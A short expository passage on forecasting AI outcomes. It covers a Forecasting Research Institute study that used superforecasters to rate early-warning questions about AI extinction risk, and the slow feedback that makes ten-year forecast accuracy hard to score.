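Another approach is to look for early signs. In a study that ended in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and shed light on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their forecasts of extinction. By that measure, the average question from the interviews was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, but the answers could still move the eight people's forecasts in the wrong direction.

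Slow feedback makes a plateau even harder to detect than a single mistake. The same wars, recessions and pandemics affect many ten-year questions, so a thousand questions may contain only a few dozen independent surprises. Tetlock and colleagues had 42 nuclear questions, but only three countries changed status. Researchers also have to wait ten years to score each new generation of AI. If accuracy on ten-year questions stopped improving between the systems of 2028 and those of 2030, researchers couldn't see it in the scores until 2040.
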